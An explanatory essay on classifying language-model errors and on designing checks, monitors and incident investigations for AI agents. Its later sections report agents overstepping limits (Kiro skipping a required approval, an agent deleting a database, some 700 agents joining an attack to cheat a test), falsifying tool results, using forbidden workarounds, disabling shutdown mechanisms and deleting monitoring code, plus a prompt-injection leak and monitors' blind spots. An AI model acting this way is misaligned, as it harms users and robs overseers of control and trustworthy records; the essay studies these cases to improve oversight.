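Researchers pay little attention to the most common category, leaving out something the question required. In one example, a model had to solve *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001 in positive integers. It found all three ordered solutions but gave only one as its final answer, which looks like a lapse. In another, a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug is for, but didn't list the inactive ingredients. GPT-4o probably misunderstood the request, so reminding it to check for forgotten items might not help.

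Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also looked at errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three tests known for demanding reasoning. About 44 percent of the errors had little to do with reasoning, and half of those were computation errors. A low score on a reasoning test is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning.

However, the 44 percent depends on where the categories divide. "Formula misapplication" is a subcategory of computation error, while "misapplication of rule" is a subcategory of logical reasoning error. In one of the computation errors, a model counted the regions that nine planes create in space. It used a formula for planes in general position, which these were not, and answered 166 instead of 48. In the human scheme this is a rule misapplication, and a calculator would not have prevented it. (The usual formula gives 130 for nine planes, so the model apparently made a second error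 that the single label leaves out.)

### What theory adds and what it misses

Categories drawn from data sort errors by how they look in the text, where a wrong formula looks like bad arithmetic. The list that Wang and colleagues drew from their jury's findings, for example, puts wrong formulas with sign errors and miscalculations. Categories drawn from theory separate wrong formulas from bad arithmetic because, in theory, the two need different remedies. But Reason's scheme has no place for an unjustified refusal or an answer in the wrong format, and someone who uses only his categories might never notice how common omissions are.

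Data-based categories can also shift when researchers repeat the analysis. Wang and colleagues warn that another run of their method can produce different labels and counts. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 of the new labels by hand, a quarter named a different error. A smaller model working from half as many errors found most of the common categories but only about half of the full list. *GRACE* (2026) got more consistent results when a second model critiqued the same reasoning steps. On one part of the test, the share of claims unsupported by the source text was 39.5 percent with the first model and 42.5 percent with the second.

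The checks on ErrorMap's accuracy are weaker than they sound. A second model accepted about 91 percent of the individual diagnoses. It also chose the assigned category over a randomly picked one about 92 percent of the time, but a random category is much easier to reject than a similar one. ErrorMap also needs a written explanation, so it can't label a reasoning-off run that contains only "£63".

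Neighboring theory-based categories are hard to keep apart in practice. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) took five classes from research on students' errors: mental typo, knowledge gap, misconception, wrong choice of procedure, and "structural blindness", which means failing to see how the parts of a problem interact. The first four roughly match slips, missing facts, bad rules and misapplied good rules. When they asked GPT-5 to write wrong answers of a given class, it missed the class in 18 of 100 attempts, including half of its attempts at structural blindness. In other trials, errors meant as misconceptions tended to come out as wrong choices of procedure, and vice versa.

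Errors written to order could still help evaluators measure a judge's labeling mistakes, once somebody has checked that each example belongs to its class.

When comparing errors with reasoning on and off, it makes sense to fix the theory-based categories beforehand, since the predictions being tested are about those categories. Labelers can also write a short free-form description of each error. Grouping those descriptions afterwards will show whether the categories missed a common type of error.

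### How widely a failure occurs

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) divides failures by how widely they occur and how stable they are. "Fundamental" failures come from a model's design or training and affect many kinds of task. "Application-specific" limitations appear in one domain, such as judging what another person believes. "Robustness" failures appear when a small change that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options, changes the answer. The survey also classifies failures by whether they involve intuitive reasoning, formal reasoning or reasoning about the physical world.

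This division complements the human one, because a rule misapplication could belong to any of the three groups. If Model F fails to apply exceptions only in ticket refunds, a better prompt for that job may be enough. If it also fails to apply them in tax and medical questions, the developer probably has to change the training. If it applies the exception when the terms come after the question but not when they come before it, the evaluator should vary the wording and order of every question.

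The groups overlap. For example, Song and colleagues describe models' human-like biases as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness problems. The word "fundamental" can also make a failure sound more permanent than the evidence supports. In their survey, they apply it to multiplication and to facts asked in reverse, but models can multiply with a code interpreter and can recall many reversed facts when they reason in writing.

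Song and colleagues want lasting collections of failures that keep old hard cases while adding new ones. Such a collection would show whether a new model has stopped making an error or only makes it in fewer cases.

### How many errors an evaluator needs

In the earlier constructed comparison, rule misapplications rose from 23 to 46 percent of errors with reasoning on. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the number of labeled errors needed in each condition is

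*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 66 errors per condition for a rise from 23 to 46 percent, and about 620 for a rise from 23 to 30 percent. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* labeled 100 errors in each language and setting. A sample of that size can reliably detect a rise from 23 percent only if the share reaches about 41 percent.

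The number of questions depends on how often the model is wrong, and the condition with fewer errors sets the size of the test.

| Error rate | Questions for 66 errors | Questions for 620 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 220 | about 2,070 |
| 12% | 550 | about 5,170 |
| 2% | 3,300 | 31,000 |

Easy benchmarks reveal little about the types of errors strong models make, because the models make so few. A model that solves 95 percent of HumanEval's 164 programming problems fails only eight. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. Long before a benchmark reaches that point, it usually produces too few errors to classify.

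When a model makes few errors, they are also more likely to come from faulty questions. If 10 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, they account for at most a twelfth of the errors of a model that gets 120 wrong, but up to half the errors of one that gets 20 wrong. In Beesetty's study, all twelve models scored zero on the faulty Bengali and Chinese versions of the puppy problem.

Errors from rerunning the same questions add less information than errors from new questions, because a model tends to repeat its errors. With *m* related results per question and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each task 13 times and found factors between 2.4 and 12.4. At those values, an evaluation that needs 66 independent errors would need roughly 160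 to 820 correlated ones. Questions that share a text cause the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on the DROP reading test.

Labeling mistakes also raise the number of errors an evaluator needs. Suppose a judge labels 20 percent of other errors as rule misapplications and misses 10 percent of the real misapplications. The rise from 23 to 46 percent would then appear as a rise from 36 to 52 percent, and the evaluator would need about 150 errors per condition instead of 66.

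A clear rise in the share of rule misapplications doesn't show whether their number changed. With reasoning on, the model stopped misapplying a rule on 36 questions in the constructed set and began misapplying one on 21 others. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 percent of the time. With 300 and 120 labeled errors, the evaluator could therefore be confident that the share had doubled but unsure that the number had fallen.

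The best way to get more errors is to write questions that are harder for the model being tested. *FailureScope* (2026) describes a group of word problems about ages on which smaller open models failed every time, while commercial models failed at most 20 percent of the time. Harder questions can change the mix of errors, so question sets that require the same knowledge at each level of difficulty, like those in *KLEAR*, are especially useful.

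### A form for reporting error types

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) audits how well-known benchmark papers report failures. A breakdown counted as complete if it named the failure categories, gave a count for each and linked the failures to tasks. Three of the twelve papers had a complete breakdown, and five didn't have even a partial one. Only one auditor scored the papers, but the standard is a sensible minimum.

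A comparison of error types needs somewhat more. The entries below come from the constructed set where possible, and the rest are invented.

| What to report | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Counts per 1,000 questions, by type and condition | Rule misapplications: 70 off, 55 on | Whether a type became rarer |
| Moves between types, with a repeat run for comparison | 155 of 180 slips corrected, 110 in a plain rerun | What reasoning fixed or spoiled |
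| Agreement between labelers | Kappa of 0.66, with the full table of labels | How far to trust differences between types |
| Share undetermined | 4% off, 17% on | Whether unclear cases could reverse the result |
| Reasoning budget | 32,000 tokens, 3 runs cut off | Whether the limit caused some errors |
| Tools allowed | None | Which systems the result applies to |

Undetermined errors can change the conclusion. With reasoning on, they make up 17 percent of the 120 errors, or about 20. If all of them were rule misapplications, that count would be 75 instead of 55, and the apparent improvement from 70 would disappear.

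Agreement between labelers is informative only if the sample includes the hard cases. In Beesetty's first results, from six languages, the judge and the human reviewers found "collapse" at nearly the same rate, 62 and 59 percent. Those happened to be the languages in which the models did best. Across all eleven languages, the rates were 66 percent for the judge and 37 percent for the reviewers.

The form should also record how many errors fit more than one category. In Beesetty's study, the share ranged from 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72 percent for Neural-Chat-7b, a much weaker model. A single label per error would describe Claude Sonnet 5's errors fairly well but Neural-Chat-7b's very badly, so comparing the two models' category percentages would make little sense.

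The last two rows are the easiest to fill in. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, both list token limits and tools among the details to report. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add the date of the run, since a provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it.

### When accuracy is enough

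Many evaluations don't need to classify errors. Accuracy is enough if a buyer is choosing between two finished models, the test resembles the real work, and all wrong answers are about equally harmful. The evaluator should still compare the models question by question and report the uncertainty. In a hypothetical example from Miller, a lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 questions is statistically significant, while a lead of 3.1 points on 164 questions is not.

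Accuracy is also the better choice when there are too few errors to classify. An evaluator who finds eight wrong answers can learn a lot by reading them all, but should describe them individually rather than report percentages.

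## Using the classification to design oversight

A theater that lets a model handle refunds needs checks that run before the money goes out, because reviewing wrong answers afterwards is too late. The most useful checks depend on the type of error, since a check that removes most slips can fail to reduce misapplied rules or even make them more common.

### Voting over five runs

Majority voting needs no second model. Software asks the same question several times in separate conversations and uses the most common answer. Suppose that each run is right with probability *p*, that the runs are independent, and that every wrong run gives the same wrong answer. The majority of five runs is then right with probability

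10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

where the terms cover three, four and five right runs. If *p* is 70 percent, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, so voting raises accuracy to about 84 percent. If *p* is 15 percent, accuracy falls to about 3 percent.

| Right in a single run | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 11 right | All 5 runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Model A, occasional slip) | 97% | 99.7% | 44% |
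| 70% | 84% | 92% | 17% |
| 15% (Model B, misapplied rule) | 3% | 0.3% | 44% |

More runs make both effects stronger. Voting also makes a misapplied rule look more trustworthy to anyone who treats agreement as confidence. All five of Model B's runs agree on the wrong refund 44 percent of the time, while a model that is right in 70 percent of runs gives five matching answers only 17 percent of the time.

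A combined accuracy score can hide an increase in errors from misapplied rules. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets each of 80 questions right in 70 percent of runs, but it tends to misapply a rule on the other 20 and gets each of those right in only 15 percent of runs. Voting raises the expected score from 59 to about 67, but it also raises the expected number of misapplied-rule errors from 17 to about 19.5, and their share of all errors from 41 to 60 percent.

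If the wrong answers differ, as Model C's guesses did, the right answer can win with only two votes out of five, and a split vote is a useful sign that the model is guessing. If the runs share a conversation, they also share any habits the model has picked up in it. Voting would then confirm the slip with the old refund rate, for example, unless the software started a fresh conversation for each run.

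A stable rule misapplication needs a different checker or a different question. The software could first prompt the model for the customer's ticket type and whether the theater refunds that type, and only then for the amount. Better still, it could read the ticket type from the booking record. A second model can also help if it doesn't misapply the same rule. Simhi and colleagues found that pairs of small models shared only a minority of their errors about facts both could otherwise recall, but they tested trivia questions, and two models may well share an error as common as refunding 75 percent.

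### A check for each type of error

The next table extends this reasoning to the other types. Its entries are predictions based on the definitions and the evidence so far, and nobody has tested them all together.

| Type of error | A check likely to catch it | A check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Recalculating with a tool, or repeating the question in fresh conversations | Asking whether the method is right |
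| Lapse | Comparing the answer with a list of the conditions, one by one | A general request to look for mistakes |
| Rule misapplication | Asking whether the rule's condition holds | Voting or recalculating |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Testing the answer against the goal | A checklist written for routine cases |
| Missing fact | Looking the fact up, or letting the model decline to answer | Asking the model to think for longer when it never stored the fact |

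Checking whether an answer meets its goal is often easier than producing the answer. Model D had to find a refund that left the customer paying full price, £168, for the two group tickets they kept. A refund of £120 would leave the theater with only £120 of the £240 the customer had paid, so a checker can reject it without knowing how to calculate the right refund.

### What a reader of the trace can catch

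Many plans for oversight rely on a person or a second model reading the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with planted errors. They gave each of 800 people one explanation of whether the behavior in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others skipped a necessary step, contradicted themselves or described something that wasn't there. Six models did the same task.

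| Explanation | People who flagged an error | Models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

Some of the people who flagged an omission probably hadn't noticed it, since 15.5 percent of readers flagged sound explanations too. Omissions are hard to find because readers have to notice something that isn't on the page, and Allwood's participants had the same trouble with their own skipped steps. Confident wording lowered the share of readers who flagged an error from 47 to 40.5 percent. Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of sound explanations did.

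Repeating the check helped much less than independent attempts would have. Park and colleagues ran a model check five times on 50 explanations of each kind. It caught every contradiction every time, but only 28 percent of omissions per attempt. Five independent attempts would have caught 81 percent of the omissions at least once (1 − 0.716⁵), but these five caught 42 percent. The check found the same omissions on most attempts and never found the rest, so repeating it mostly repeated the same mistakes, much as voting does when a model misapplies a rule.

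Changing the checker's instructions did more. The checker found 31 percent of omissions with a general prompt and 79 percent with one that listed the types of error, and it wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound explanations with either. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90 percent but also flagged half of the sound explanations. If 10 explanations in 100 contained an omission, a person using the omission prompt would have to read 54 flagged explanations to find nine of them, compared with 26 to find about eight using the prompt that listed error types.

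*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which a monitoring model had to identify the first wrong step in a trace. Across four monitors, the success rate was 62 to 92 percent for calculation errors, 68 to 100 percent for logical fallacies, and 34 to 50 percent when the trace silently dropped a condition stated in the question. Without a list of error types in the prompt, one monitor's rate for dropped conditions was 18 percent instead of 34, while the other monitors' rates differed by 8 points or less. The test may understate how well monitors detect dropped conditions, because a missing condition has no line of its own in the trace.

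The errors with dropped conditions include lapses and some misapplied rules, such as when a model calculates a refund without mentioning that the ticket was a sale ticket. So the monitors were weakest on errors that voting and recalculation also miss.

Neither experiment shows that seeing the reasoning helps, because every reader saw it. A fair test would give some readers only the question and the answer. Those readers would have to work the problem out themselves, which may be the better way to catch a wrong answer. It fails when flawed reasoning leads to a right answer, because a reader who only compares final answers has no reason to object to a flawed step. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave models such solutions to grade. In a sample of 100 of the models' grading traces, people judged that the model had solved the problem afresh in 38 and followed the student's steps in 62.

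It is sensible for readers to list the conditions an answer must meet before they open the trace. They can then compare what they read with the list, and are less likely to adopt a fluent explanation's criteria for a correct answer.

### How far monitors can rely on traces

A monitor can also read a trace to work out what influenced a model's behavior, rather than to check its steps. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a set of tests in which the monitor sees the task and the trace but not the final answer. In one test, which resembles the planted-hint study by Chen and colleagues, the monitor must judge whether a hint influenced the model.

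The same paper measured how well 12 models could follow instructions about their own traces, such as to write in a certain style or leave something out. Whether models with more control over their traces were harder to monitor depended on the instruction and the test.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can read and follow the trace at all. It treats this separately from faithfulness, since a clear argument may not be the one that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, each with its own way of failing, and proposes an indicator for each that developers could publish. If several indicators show problems at once, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition.

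These measures apply mostly to behavior that needs reasoning. A model that plans a long deception may have to write down some of the plan, and a monitor can look for it. But a model doesn't need to write out a plan to miscopy a digit or skip a single approval. A monitor that is good at finding plans may therefore do little to catch slips or very short violations.

### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

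Once an error has done harm, an investigator needs more than the trace. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted human-factors methods to this job. They divide an agent's work into four functions, any of which can fail, and illustrate them with an agent adding payments to a website:

- observation, as when the agent overlooks a part of the code that already does what it needs
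- understanding, as when it doesn't realize that subscriptions require repeated billing
- decision-making, as when it builds its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one
- action execution, as when it leaves out the code that handles errors

Identifying which function failed locates an error but doesn't fully classify it. Many execution failures are slips, but decision-making failures can be of different types. Relying on a rule of thumb without considering alternatives is usually a rule misapplication, while forgetting the goal is a lapse. Ezell and colleagues use the functions to generate hypotheses and don't assume that agents think like people.

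These failures have two other groups of causes. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.

Different causes show up in different records. The table applies the paper's list to the case of the customer whose booking seemed not to exist after the model wrote 4 March as 03/04/2026.

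| Record | Causes it can reveal | What it would show about the booking |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | System | Whether the software changed the date on its way to the tool |
| User's messages and outside information | Contextual | How the customer gave the date |
| Tool documentation, version and errors | Contextual | Whether the tool's description specified a format |
| Reasoning trace, actions and timestamps | All three groups | Which date the model had in mind and which it sent |
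| Model version and settings | Mainly useful for rerunning the case | How often the same model makes this error |

Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent even made an error. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues conclude from the public information that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognized them and complied anyway. They would need the logs and the reasoning traces to find out which.

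Keeping every log raises privacy concerns because logs contain private messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a limited time by default, and for longer where agents handle money or other risky tasks. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which rules out much of this analysis.

### Looking past the last error

The model in the booking example should write dates correctly, but human-factors specialists warn against stopping at that conclusion. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies two of the field's distinctions to AI agents. The first is between active errors, which have an immediate effect, like a pilot's error in flight, and latent errors, which have no effect until circumstances expose them, like a mechanic's error in an earlier repair. The second is between a person approach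 to investigation, which blames and corrects the individual, and a system approach, which also examines the conditions around the individual.

The wrong date was the active error. The latent errors were in the booking system, which accepted an ambiguous date and gave the same reply whether the booking didn't exist or the search was wrong. Retraining the model might make the slip rarer, but the next model, or a tired employee, could still make it. If the system required the month as a word and repeated the date it had searched for, it would catch the slip no matter who made it.

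*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a more serious example. Amazon gave its Kiro agent a bug to fix. The agent, which had inherited an engineer's access rights, skipped a required two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An investigator who examined only the agent's final command would leave the inherited access in place.

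That case is one of 695 incidents with deployed AI systems that the researchers collected from two public databases. They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure according to what happened between the agent and the people affected. Some types occur while the agent is working, such as when users can't see what it is doing or can't stop it. Others occur after something has gone wrong, such as when nobody notices or nobody can undo it. The rest develop over time, such as when people come to depend on the agent. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent worked largely on its own.

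This scheme helps decide where to put a check, although it doesn't identify slips or misapplied rules. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. An alert would have been useless at that speed, whether the deletion was a slip or a mistake. The company needed an approval step before the deletion, or a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

Coders agreed well on the 12 types, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93, partly because they worked from observable evidence rather than inferred intentions. The name "boundary violation" is misleading for anyone used to the human scheme. It means that the agent did more than the user asked, as when OpenAI's Operator was asked to find cheap eggs and bought a dozen. The agent may have misunderstood the request, so this isn't necessarily a violation in the human-factors sense. The counts reflect what people reported, so they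 don't measure how common each failure is in use.

### When the model knows the rule

Every remedy so far suits a model that would have followed an instruction if it had remembered, understood or known it. In a violation, the model knows the instruction and breaks it anyway. Suppose the theater requires a manager's approval for refunds over £50, and the model issues a £63 refund without it. A reminder should help if the model forgot the rule, but it adds no information if the model knew the rule and skipped the approval to finish sooner.

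The wrong remedy can do harm if it makes people feel safe. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models take harmful actions, gives the example of a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that deleted the code deliberately will find a way around the filter. Violations call for limits that the model can't change, fewer permissions, and an investigation of what else it has done.

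In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test began communicating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that the agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help them and other agents cheat on the test. Better arithmetic, more facts or a clearer statement of the task would not have addressed their decision to join despite knowing this.

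Agents also falsified some tool results in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, though all the cases it found were small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the falsification seemed mostly meant to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely to deceive humans. An investigator who relied on those results would still have had a false record, so at least one copy of the logs should come from a system the agents can't alter.

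### Telling a violation from a slip

A violation can look exactly like a slip in the log, which shows a £63 refund and no approval in either case. A model trying to avoid blame also has reason to break a rule where an innocent explanation is available, and its trace may not mention the rule.

The opposite mistake is also common. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more innocent explanation. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but used another when the first was corrupted. It stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. In another case, models disabled a shutdown mechanism because they were unsure whether finishing their math problems took priority, and they stopped when the instructions made the priority clear.

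Changing the situation can therefore help to separate the causes. The table applies this to the missing approval.

| Test | If the model forgot | If it misunderstood the rule | If it knowingly broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether this refund needs approval | Says yes | Says no | Says yes |
| Restate the rule clearly just before the refund | Error mostly disappears | Error mostly disappears | May continue |
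| Make approval more laborious | Little change | Little change | Happens more often |
| Offer a way to keep the refund out of a review | Little interest | Little interest | May use it |

No single row is decisive. A model that knowingly breaks a rule may stop after a reminder, particularly if it recognizes the test. A laborious approval process also puts more text between the rule and the refund, which could make a lapse more likely. Errors that always save the model work are suspicious, but they don't prove that it knowingly broke the rule, because a strong habit can also push every error the same way.

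The essay's longest example shows how such an investigation works. The investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some software and then save its changes. The check blocked the changes because of old errors in the software, so the model had to either fix all the errors or use a workaround that the instructions prohibited. It used a workaround in 13 percent of runs, sometimes after writing that the fixes would be a lot of work.

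The workarounds became steadily rarer as the investigators left fewer old errors in place. When asked what someone else should do in the same situation, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not simply misunderstood the job. The investigators also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model trying to hide its workarounds should choose the narrower review more often after using one than after fixing the errors properly, but the investigators never saw this difference.

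The investigators concluded that the model was avoiding work, but they found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove. Skipping the fixes still looks like a violation under the human-factors definition, because the model deliberately departed from its instructions and a violation doesn't require an attempt to deceive. The investigators also warned that the model might have recognized the review choice as a test or found it confusing.

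All of these tests require rerunning the incident, so the essay recommends keeping at least the full message history and copies of the agent's files. Even those may not be enough if the agent used a live website or another outside service, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates.
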